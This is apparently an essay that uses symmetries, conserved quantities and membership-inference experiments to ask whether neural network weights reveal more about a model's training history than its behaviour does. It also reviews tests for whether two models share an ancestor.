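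If "invariant" means unchanged by reordering and rescaling, the conclusion depends on identifiability. The conclusion can fail for the earlier network p, whose output bias is invariant in this sense but can be −10 or −6 for the same function. Suppose two developers are equally likely to have trained p, and one's training always produces an output bias of −10 and the other's always produces −6. The output bias then reveals which developer trained p, which is one bit of information that behaviour can't provide.

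The fewer symmetries one considers, the more statistics count as invariant. If reordering is the only symmetry considered, for example, the sum of squared weights is invariant, and it differs between f and g even though they are the same function.

If we overlook one of a transformer's symmetries, we can mistake a statistic for an invariant. In an attention head without rotary encoding, softmax cancels the key bias b, so b can take any value without affecting the head's behaviour. Shifting b can change the vector Qbᵀ, where Q is the query matrix, so Qbᵀ is not invariant. It looks invariant if the list of symmetries leaves out these shifts, because inserting an invertible matrix M between the queries and keys changes both Q and b but not Qbᵀ. For the earlier example head with b = (5, 2), Qbᵀ is (5, 7) before and after M is inserted.

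### Partial knowledge of the behaviour

In practice the investigator knows only some behaviour B, such as the answers to a few thousand prompts. More weight settings fit B than fit the whole function F, and T can differ among those that fit B, so I(H; T | B) can be positive even when I(H; T | F) is zero.

In Singh's experiment, for example, there were fewer measurements than entries in the matrix, so infinitely many matrices fit them. Gradient descent and Adam both fitted the measurements almost perfectly, so one could tell which optimizer had produced a solution from its rank, but not from its outputs on the training data.

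There is a limit to what a statistic can add in this way. If the function determines T, then

I(H; T | B) ≤ I(H; F | B)

so T can't provide more information about the history than the rest of the function would. Computing it from the file only saves the investigator from making more queries.

Reading the weights may save a very large number of queries. Konda considers an investigator who measures how the outputs of a stack of softmax attention layers respond to small inputs, by taking derivatives at the point where every token is zero. The last layer's attention scores first affect these derivatives at order 19 in a stack of three layers and at order 55 in a stack of four. The investigator could instead compute the last layer's effective parameters from the weight file with a few matrix multiplications.

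### Statistics that are hard to compute from queries

Mutual information does not depend on computing time. If a network's outputs determine a statistic, the statistic's conditional information given those outputs is zero, even if computing it from them would take longer than the age of the universe.

Suppose a developer builds networks, each with its own random key, that compute one of two secure pseudorandom functions depending on which dataset the developer used. As in the earlier secret-key example, a few hundred outputs would almost certainly determine the function, and so the dataset, but no efficient algorithm could identify the function from those outputs. An investigator with the file could see which function the network computes.

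Ordinary trained networks may be easier, but the label-only attack on one with about 14,000 weights still took 106 billion queries. An investigator with a limited budget can therefore learn a great deal from an invariant statistic, even if it contains no information beyond the network's full behaviour.

### Weights that the function leaves free

More time and queries would narrow both gaps, but they can't identify weights that have no effect on the function. In Konda's example, a layer makes all tokens equal, so an audit of inputs and outputs can't even determine whether a later layer's score matrix is zero.

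A dead neuron in the digit classifier's second hidden layer shows how such weights can preserve a trace of training. ReLU is flat where the neuron's sum is negative, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to the incoming weights and bias. The gradient for each outgoing weight is a multiple of the neuron's output, which is zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves all 139 of the neuron's parameters unchanged once the neuron dies, so the file contains their values from that step. Weight decay would shrink them all by the same factor.

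The direction of the vector formed by a dead neuron's incoming weights and bias is an invariant statistic. Neither rescaling nor decay changes it, and an investigator can find the neuron by its signs wherever it is in the layer. The network's function doesn't determine this direction. Because the direction depends on 129 numbers, an exact match between dead neurons in two models is not plausibly due to chance. Either the models share an ancestor, or their developers started from the same random numbers and the neurons never received a gradient.

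A neuron that is inactive on every training image is also frozen, even if some unusual input would activate it. If such an input exists, queries far from the training data might recover the neuron's direction.

Softmax cancels the key bias, so behaviour doesn't determine it and its gradient is always zero. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) gives the full derivation. Without weight decay, the key bias stays at its initial value during training. Many developers initialize biases to zero, and the key bias then remains zero. Mixing the head's coordinates changes the entries of a nonzero bias but can't make the whole bias zero. Whether the bias is zero is therefore invariant under mixing, and it depends on how the developer initialized it.

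If the bias started with random entries of a known typical size, its size after training gives a rough measure of how long weight decay acted on it. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived the rate of shrinkage for a similar case, the sums of last-layer weights, which don't affect the output of a softmax. These sums shrink by a factor of exp(−λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the learning rate added up over all steps. The prediction closely matched measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0001 and 40,000 steps, λt is 0.4 and the factor is 0.67. Measuring this factor would reveal only λt, since twice the decay and half the steps give the same result.

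These calculations assume exact arithmetic. Rounding produces tiny gradients even for a key bias, and Adam could turn them into noticeable steps because it divides each gradient by its typical size.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Working neurons can also preserve a record of their initialization. Consider a ReLU neuron that contributes v·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. When the neuron is active, the gradients are

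- δ·(w·x + b) for v,
- δ·v·x for w,
- δ·v for b.

Multiplying each gradient by its own weight gives δ·v·(w·x + b) for v, and the same total for w and b together. When the neuron is inactive, both are zero. Under gradient flow, the squared size of a group of weights changes at −2 times this product, so ‖w‖² + b² and v² always change at the same rate. Their difference

D = ‖w‖² + b² − v²

therefore keeps its initial value. The gradients for a whole dataset are averages over examples, so the result holds for any data.

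For the first neuron of f, D is 6 − 64 = −58. Suppose f outputs 15 on the input (1, 1) and the target is 14. If the loss is half the squared error, δ is 15 − 14 = 1. The gradients are 2 for v, (8, 8) for w and 8 for b. The two products are 8 × 2 = 16 and 1 × 8 + 2 × 8 − 1 × 8 = 16, as required.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron in a deep ReLU network, where v² becomes the sum of all squared outgoing weights. They also trained a network with three weight matrices by gradient descent with small steps. When they drew all the weights from the same distribution, the squared sizes of the matrices started near 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The gap between the first two was about 9 at the start and 9.9 after 10,000 steps, although the first matrix's squared size had grown more than fivefold.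 A run that started with balanced matrices ended at 42.9, 43.8 and 43.7, so it was still possible to tell from the final weights which initialization each run had used.

In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved a similar law for attention, in which gradient flow conserves the matrices QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OOᵀ for each head. A head of width 128 therefore has 16,512 separate conserved numbers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found additional quantities that are conserved for ReLU neurons only while the neurons stay always active.

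None of these quantities is an invariant statistic. Rescaling changes D from −58 in f to 92 in g, and multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by about 1.81 would make D zero. In the example attention head, inserting M changes the first entry of QᵀQ − KᵀK from −2 to 0. Putting the weights into a canonical form before measuring them discards this evidence.

Looking for a better conserved quantity doesn't avoid the problem either. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), gives a method for finding every quantity that gradient flow conserves on all datasets. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with different kinks, these quantities are all functions of the neurons' D values. Rescaling can change each D independently, so none of these quantities is a continuously varying invariant statistic.

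Signs are a partial exception. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) notes that if a neuron starts balanced, with D = 0, its outgoing weight never changes sign. The same is true if D is negative, because v² can then never fall to zero. Both neurons of f have negative D, so if gradient flow produced these weights, f started with one positive and one negative outgoing weight, as it has now. Rescaling by positive factors can't change these signs, and the direction in which the function bends at each kink reveals them. But only someone who had the original file or knew how the developer initialized the network could be sure that the signs haven't changed since initialization.

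### What real training does to it

Weight decay multiplies D by exp(−2λt). With λt = 0.4, as before, a D of −58 would become −26. Marcotte and colleagues proved that decay affects every conserved quantity in a similarly predictable way, so an investigator who knew λt could undo the effect.

Finite steps add a change that depends on the data. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) gives an exact formula for whole layers, and the same calculation works for one neuron. Each gradient descent step changes D by the square of the learning rate times the difference between the squared gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights. In the example above, the squared gradients are 192 and 4, so a step with learning rate 0.01 changes D by 0.0001 × 188 = 0.0188, from −58 to −57.9812.

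Medeiros found that the drift over a whole training run grew roughly as the learning rate to the power 1.1 to 1.6, so a tenth of the learning rate would make the drift about 13 to 40 times smaller. The power is less than two because training with larger steps reaches a minimum sooner, so fewer steps have large gradients.

If weight decay and finite steps act together, D's initial value fades while recent gradients keep adding to it. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, where the measured differences closely followed their formula. After long training with decay, D is evidence about the later part of training rather than the initialization.

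Large steps can also push D towards zero. Training often reaches a regime called the edge of stability, where the loss curves so sharply that the weights oscillate from step to step. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied this in a model with two weights, u and v, whose product should equal a target y. The oscillation shrinks u² − v² until training becomes stable, and the difference then usually stops changing at a nonzero value. At a learning rate η, its final size is at most 2√(1/η² − y²), which is 3.46 for y = 1 and η = 0.5. In that case, a final difference of 5 would rule out gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 0.5, provided nobody had rescaled the weights.

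Adam doesn't conserve D even with infinitely small steps. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam in which every weight moves at the same speed, and their numerical search found no conserved quantities for attention or for two-layer linear networks. The only exception was a model with two weights, which conserves |u| − |v|. The effect of weight decay also depends on the variant of Adam. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), AdamW steers different layers towards the same ratio of gradient size to weight size, while the original Adam with a penalty on large weights doesn't.

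Training with Adam can also cause a difference between networks that initially has no effect on behaviour to affect it later. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the coordinates inside each attention head. Gradient descent kept the two models equivalent up to rounding, but with Adam they computed different functions from the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

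### Which evidence survives tampering

If a statistic adds information beyond the exact function, it must take different values at two weight settings that compute that function. Anyone who has the weight file and can find the second setting could substitute it, which would remove the evidence without changing any output. A statistic that the function determines can't be altered this way.

| Evidence | Unchanged by reordering and rescaling neurons? | Determined by the exact function? | What it can preserve |
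|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute path products of f | Yes | Yes | Nothing that the function doesn't |
| Output bias of p | Yes | No | Which of two solutions training reached |
| Direction of a dead neuron's incoming weights and bias | Yes | No | The neuron's state when it died |
| Whether a key bias is zero | Yes | No | How the developer initialized it |
| D | No | No | The initial balance or recent gradients |

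Overwriting is easy in most of these cases. Namazifar and colleagues set every entry of the key biases in trained language models to 0, to 1, to 10 or to random values between −5 and 5, and the models' final hidden states changed only by rounding errors. Dead neurons can be given new negative weights. As for D, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves that each pair of matrices that can trade scale has exactly one rescaling that makes their sizes equal, so balancing a model removes all information about how unequal they were. Someone might balance a model to prepare it for compression, without meaning to hide anything.

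Rescaling is harmless only if training is over. One experiment in the same paper rescaled the matrices of a partly trained language model with 124 million weights, which barely changed its loss at first. After further training, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered copy. Rebalancing the matrices during the further training reduced the gap to at most 0.02.

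How well the function protects a statistic from forgery also depends on whether its behaviour must be preserved exactly. Someone who accepts tiny changes in behaviour can forge some statistics that the exact function determines, for example by using two spare neurons to inflate f's sum of absolute path products. Lowering that sum is harder, because even approximate outputs set a minimum for it, and going far below that minimum would visibly change the outputs.

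Finding a trace is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. A developer who copied a model could have overwritten its dead neurons, so a mismatch doesn't rule out copying. If the other model's weights were never public, a match is hard to explain innocently, because even someone who planted it would have needed access to those weights.

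## Experiments comparing weights and behaviour as evidence of training

Most experiments that compare weights with behaviour concern the training data. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Researchers have attempted it from both outputs and weights, often on the same models, so it is useful for testing whether weights reveal more.

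### When the loss is enough

A model usually has a lower loss on examples it trained on. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under one assumption an attacker needs nothing from the model except its loss on the example in question. They assume that training is random and ends at weights θ with probability proportional to

exp(−(total loss of θ on the training examples) / T)

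where the temperature T measures how random the training is.

Adding an example to the training set multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the model's loss on that example. The probabilities must still add up to one, so we also divide by a constant, which we can write as exp(−τ/T). Roughly, τ is the typical loss on the example for models that never saw it. For given other training data, the logarithm of the odds that the example was in the training set therefore changes by

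(τ − ℓ)/T

Suppose T is 0.5, the typical loss τ is 2 and this model's loss is 0.5. The log odds rise by 3, so if half of all candidates are members, the probability that this one is a member is 95%. The attacker has to estimate τ but doesn't need the model's weights to do so.

Under this assumption, the training data can't make one weight setting in a fibre more likely than another, because they all have the same losses. A model's position in its fibre would therefore carry no information about its training data, even if its weights were not identifiable. Real training doesn't work like this. For example, a neuron that dies halfway through training keeps weights that earlier training examples helped to set.

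The result has nevertheless been influential. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the nearly equal performance of the two kinds of attack as one reason for studying only attacks that use the model's outputs.

### What stochastic gradient descent changes

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject the assumption about where training ends. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and its steps don't shrink to zero, so the weights keep moving around a minimum. The randomness of the batches moves the weights more in steep directions, which offsets the stronger pull back towards the minimum in those directions. The probability that training ends at given weights therefore depends mainly on their distance from the minimum,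 not on their loss.

Suppose two weights, a and b, add 50a² + 0.5b² to the loss near a minimum at (0, 0). The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) both add 0.5, so they are equally likely under Sablayrolles and colleagues' formula. Under Suri and colleagues' formula, (0.1, 0) is much more likely because it is ten times closer to the minimum.

Adding a training example moves the minimum of the training loss. An attacker can estimate this shift from the example's gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of the loss function's second derivatives. Suri and colleagues' inverse Hessian attack combines the example's loss with the size of the shift and its alignment with the gradient of the loss on the other training examples. The attack requires the weights, the training settings and all the other training examples.

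They compared it with LiRA, a leading attack that uses only the model's outputs. LiRA trains many other models, some on the example in question and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that example the target model's loss resembles. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show the share of members each attack identifies when it mislabels only 0.1% of non-members as members.

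| Task and model | AUC, LiRA | AUC, inverse Hessian | Members found, LiRA | Members found, inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, two-layer network | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Clothing images, two-layer network | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Odd or even digits, logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Purchases (smaller dataset), four-layer network | 0.843 | 0.768 | 9.09% | 12.12% |

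The weights helped most on the first task, where the network had 32 hidden neurons. The difference on clothing images is within the experimental variation. Unsurprisingly, the weights gave no advantage for the logistic regression on digit images. That model has only 785 weights and no hidden neurons, so anyone who can see its numerical outputs can solve for all the weights. In the last row, the inverse Hessian attack reached 0.768 only after the researchers adjusted a constant added to the Hessian's eigenvalues to make it invertible. With the original constant, the attack reached 0.691.

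Suri and colleagues tested whether the inverse Hessian attack did well simply because it knew the rest of the training set, by giving the same knowledge to attacks that use only the model's outputs. On the smaller purchase dataset, the best of these reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the inverse Hessian attack. But the inverse Hessian attack loses much of its advantage when it doesn't have all the other records. With 90% of them, its AUC fell to 0.733, slightly below LiRA's 0.743, though it still found more members at the 0.1% error rate (4.17% against 2.79%).

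The two kinds of attack also find different members. With the error rate set at about 30%, LiRA and the inverse Hessian attack gave the same answer for only 44% of the members tested. An auditor could therefore learn more by running both attacks than by running only one.

Suri and colleagues conclude that access to outputs is not sufficient for optimal membership inference. They show only that the loss on one example isn't sufficient, which is a weaker claim than saying the exact function isn't. If a network's weights are identifiable, someone who knew its exact function could recover them up to symmetry and compute a Hessian at the recovered weights. The result could still differ from the developer's, because the attack measures lengths in weight space, which the symmetries can change.

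### Weights in place of knowledge about training

LiRA works best when the attacker can train models the way the developer did, but an investigator reconstructing a training history usually doesn't know how to do that. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for this situation. It needs only the weights and a pool of candidates that includes at least part of the training set.

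The attack relies on a theorem about ReLU networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. If gradient flow continues after such a network classifies every training example correctly, the direction of its weights approaches a solution of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that classify every example by a margin of at least 1. At such a solution, the weights are a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example:

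θ = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + ⋯

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker computes this gradient for every candidate and solves for the coefficients, which should be large for training examples near the decision boundary and small for non-members.

Golbari and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 image classifiers, which don't strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions. They gave LiRA 256 comparison models and then withheld information about the target's training. These are the shares of members found on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

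| What the attacker doesn't know | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Which candidates come from the training distribution | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of candidates that are members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA did better than ImpMIA, which uses the weights, when only one kind of information was missing, but ImpMIA did better when all three were. ImpMIA's apparent improvement in the last two rows may come from the larger pool of candidates, which affects this measure. The AUCs in the last row were almost equal, at 0.88 for LiRA and 0.87 for ImpMIA, so ImpMIA's advantage was limited to the candidates it was most confident about.

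Rescaling the weights can also remove this evidence without changing the network's function. Take a single neuron, v·ReLU(wx), and one training example with x = 1 and a required output of at least 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are w = v = 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is also (1, 1), so the weights equal λ times the gradient with λ = 1. Rescaling to w = 2 and v = 0.5 preserves the function but changes the gradient to (0.5, 2), and no multiple of that equals (2, 0.5). For a simple ReLU network, an investigator could undo the rescaling by first balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, since the smallest weights are always balanced.

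Attacks that use gradient sizes have the same weakness. Kim proved that if every attention head has a nonzero gradient, rescaling the heads can put their gradient sizes in any order without changing the model's function.

### Membership in language models

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *G-Drift MIA*. They fine-tuned three models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on questions and answers. For each candidate example, they took one gradient step that made the model worse at it, then measured how far the model's scores and internal activations moved. A simple classifier used seven such measurements to decide whether the example had been in the fine-tuning data. They report that this method works much better than attacks based on confidence, perplexity or comparison models.

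The choice of non-members makes this hard to interpret. Some were questions paired with wrong answers, and others concerned events after the model's original training. A model could respond differently to these than to members just because it had learned the right answers, even from other data. The paper also describes members' internal changes as smaller than non-members' in one passage and more noticeable in another.

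An attack that sees only generated text can also do well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) prompts a model with the start of a document and checks how much of the model's continuation overlaps with the original. It reports results as good as or better than those of leading "white-box" attacks, and they tended to improve with more samples. However, the paper contrasts its method with attacks that need hidden states or output probabilities. If "white-box" includes attacks that need output probabilities, beating them doesn't show that text reveals as much as weights.

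### Training settings and weight statistics

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) trained many small convolutional networks and predicted their accuracy from simple statistics of each layer's weights. Reordering neurons doesn't change these statistics, but rescaling can. Accuracy is a property of behaviour, so anyone with test data could measure it directly. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh and colleagues (2018) predicted a model's architecture and training settings, including the optimizer, from its answers to queries. The two studies used different models and predicted different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether weights or behaviour reveal more about training.

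*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, September 2026) compares weights and behaviour as evidence of training on the same models. Preen and Smith trained 44 ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and another 44 on a dataset of numerical features. The networks had one to eight hidden layers and differed in width, learning rate and weight decay. They measured how well LiRA could identify each network's training examples, then tried to predict LiRA's success from the weights and from the gap between training and test accuracy.

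Their best predictor from the weights was stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. It measures how many directions the matrix uses substantially. Here is the share of the variation in LiRA's AUC that each predictor explained:

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | Numerical features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 43% | 38% |
| Logarithm of stable rank | 68% | 32% |
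| Both | 82% | 62% |

The weights clearly added information beyond the accuracy gap, but the gap is a weak summary of behaviour. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy alone had a rank correlation of 0.77 with LiRA's AUC, higher than the gap's 0.68 and not far below stable rank's 0.87. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank mainly reflected the size of the network, which an investigator would already know. They fitted the predictors to only 44 networks at a time and did not test them on new ones.

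Stable rank isn't an invariant statistic. The first-layer weights of f have rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are perpendicular and equally long, so their stable rank is 2. In g, the first row is (4, 8), and the stable rank is 85/80, or about 1.06.

None of these studies compares invariant weight statistics with full behavioural access. To make that comparison, researchers could take many models with known training histories and put their weights into a canonical form. One predictor of training history would receive the architecture and as many outputs as it requested, on training data, test data and unusual inputs. A second would also receive the invariant statistics. If the second were more accurate on new models, that would be evidence that the weights helped in practice, though the first might still do as well with more queries or a better method.

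### Shared origin

Tests of shared ancestry make clearer use of information that behaviour does not reveal, such as the order of a network's neurons. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random initializations. If they did, the order of the neurons in one is unrelated to the order in the other. The test compares the weights of neurons in matching positions, then shuffles one model's neurons many times and counts how often a shuffled copy matches the other model as well as the original does. If the models are independent, the probability that none of 99 shuffled copies matches as well is at most 1 in 100.

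The paper applied tests of this kind to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture whose ancestry is publicly recorded. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs, including pairs with fine-tuned models.

As a baseline, it also measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed. Shuffling can't turn this measure into a probability, because every shuffled copy would get the same score. Similar outputs can also come from similar data or from distillation. The shuffling test doesn't depend on what data either developer used.

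This test relies on the order of the neurons, which behaviour cannot determine, and someone who copies a model can destroy that evidence by shuffling them. The paper therefore adds a robust test for gated feedforward layers, where each neuron computes two weighted sums. It matches the two models' neurons once by the first sum and once by the second. The two matchings tend to agree if the models are related, whatever order the neurons are in, but agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

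If both models' weights were identifiable, their exact functions would determine the result of the robust test, but nobody knows how to recover the internal neurons of a large language model from queries.

### Fine-tuning as a test

So far, "behaviour" has meant the outputs of a fixed model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune their models, and the result of fine-tuning can depend on weights that the original model's function doesn't determine.

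A single training step can reveal an invariant statistic that the original function does not determine. The two versions of the earlier network p, with output biases of −10 and −6, both output −5 at (3, 0) and −4 at (−3, 0). Suppose we train each for one step of gradient descent on the input (3, 0), with a target of −4, half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The step updates two neurons in the first version but only the third neuron in the second, because only those neurons are active at this input. Afterwards, the first version outputs about −4.06 at (−3, 0) and the second about −3.99.

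Fine-tuning can also reveal differences in scale. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves that no standard optimizer treats all rescaled versions of a transformer alike at a shared learning rate. If we multiply one matrix by c and divide its partner by c, the first matrix needs updates c times as large to keep the two models equivalent. But its gradient becomes c times smaller, so gradient descent makes a smaller update, while Adam's update stays about the same size.

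In the paper's simplest example, the model is a product ab and the loss is (ab)²/2. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a product of 1. Adam's first step, with a learning rate of 0.01, lowers every weight by 0.01. The products become 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 and 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.899. (Singh's experiment, in which gradient descent kept pairs of transformers equivalent, used rotations, which don't change the sizes of the matrices.)

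The paper also tested this on a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. Dividing the query matrices by 8 and multiplying the key matrices by 8 left the model's predictions unchanged. After 200 fine-tuning steps with AdamW, the edited model's most likely next token differed from that of a balanced version at 7.3% of test positions. Putting both models in the balanced form before fine-tuning made the two runs identical.

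Ordinary training leaves smaller differences of this kind. Fine-tuning GPT-2 from its released weights instead of the balanced version changed the most likely token at only 0.65% of positions. In Pythia 410M, another language model, the query and key matrices started out nearly equal in size, but after training their sizes differed by a factor of up to about 6 in the deeper layers. In the larger Pythia 1B, their sizes stayed within about 4% of each other, so the imbalance is not a simple measure of how long training lasted.

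The paper does not infer a model's history from its response to fine-tuning. That would require reference models with known histories, and an investigator would have to fine-tune every model on the same data in the same order, since both affect the result. A commercial service might not allow this. Someone with the weights can measure the sizes of the matrices directly, so the test would be most useful to an investigator who can fine-tune a model but cannot see its weights.
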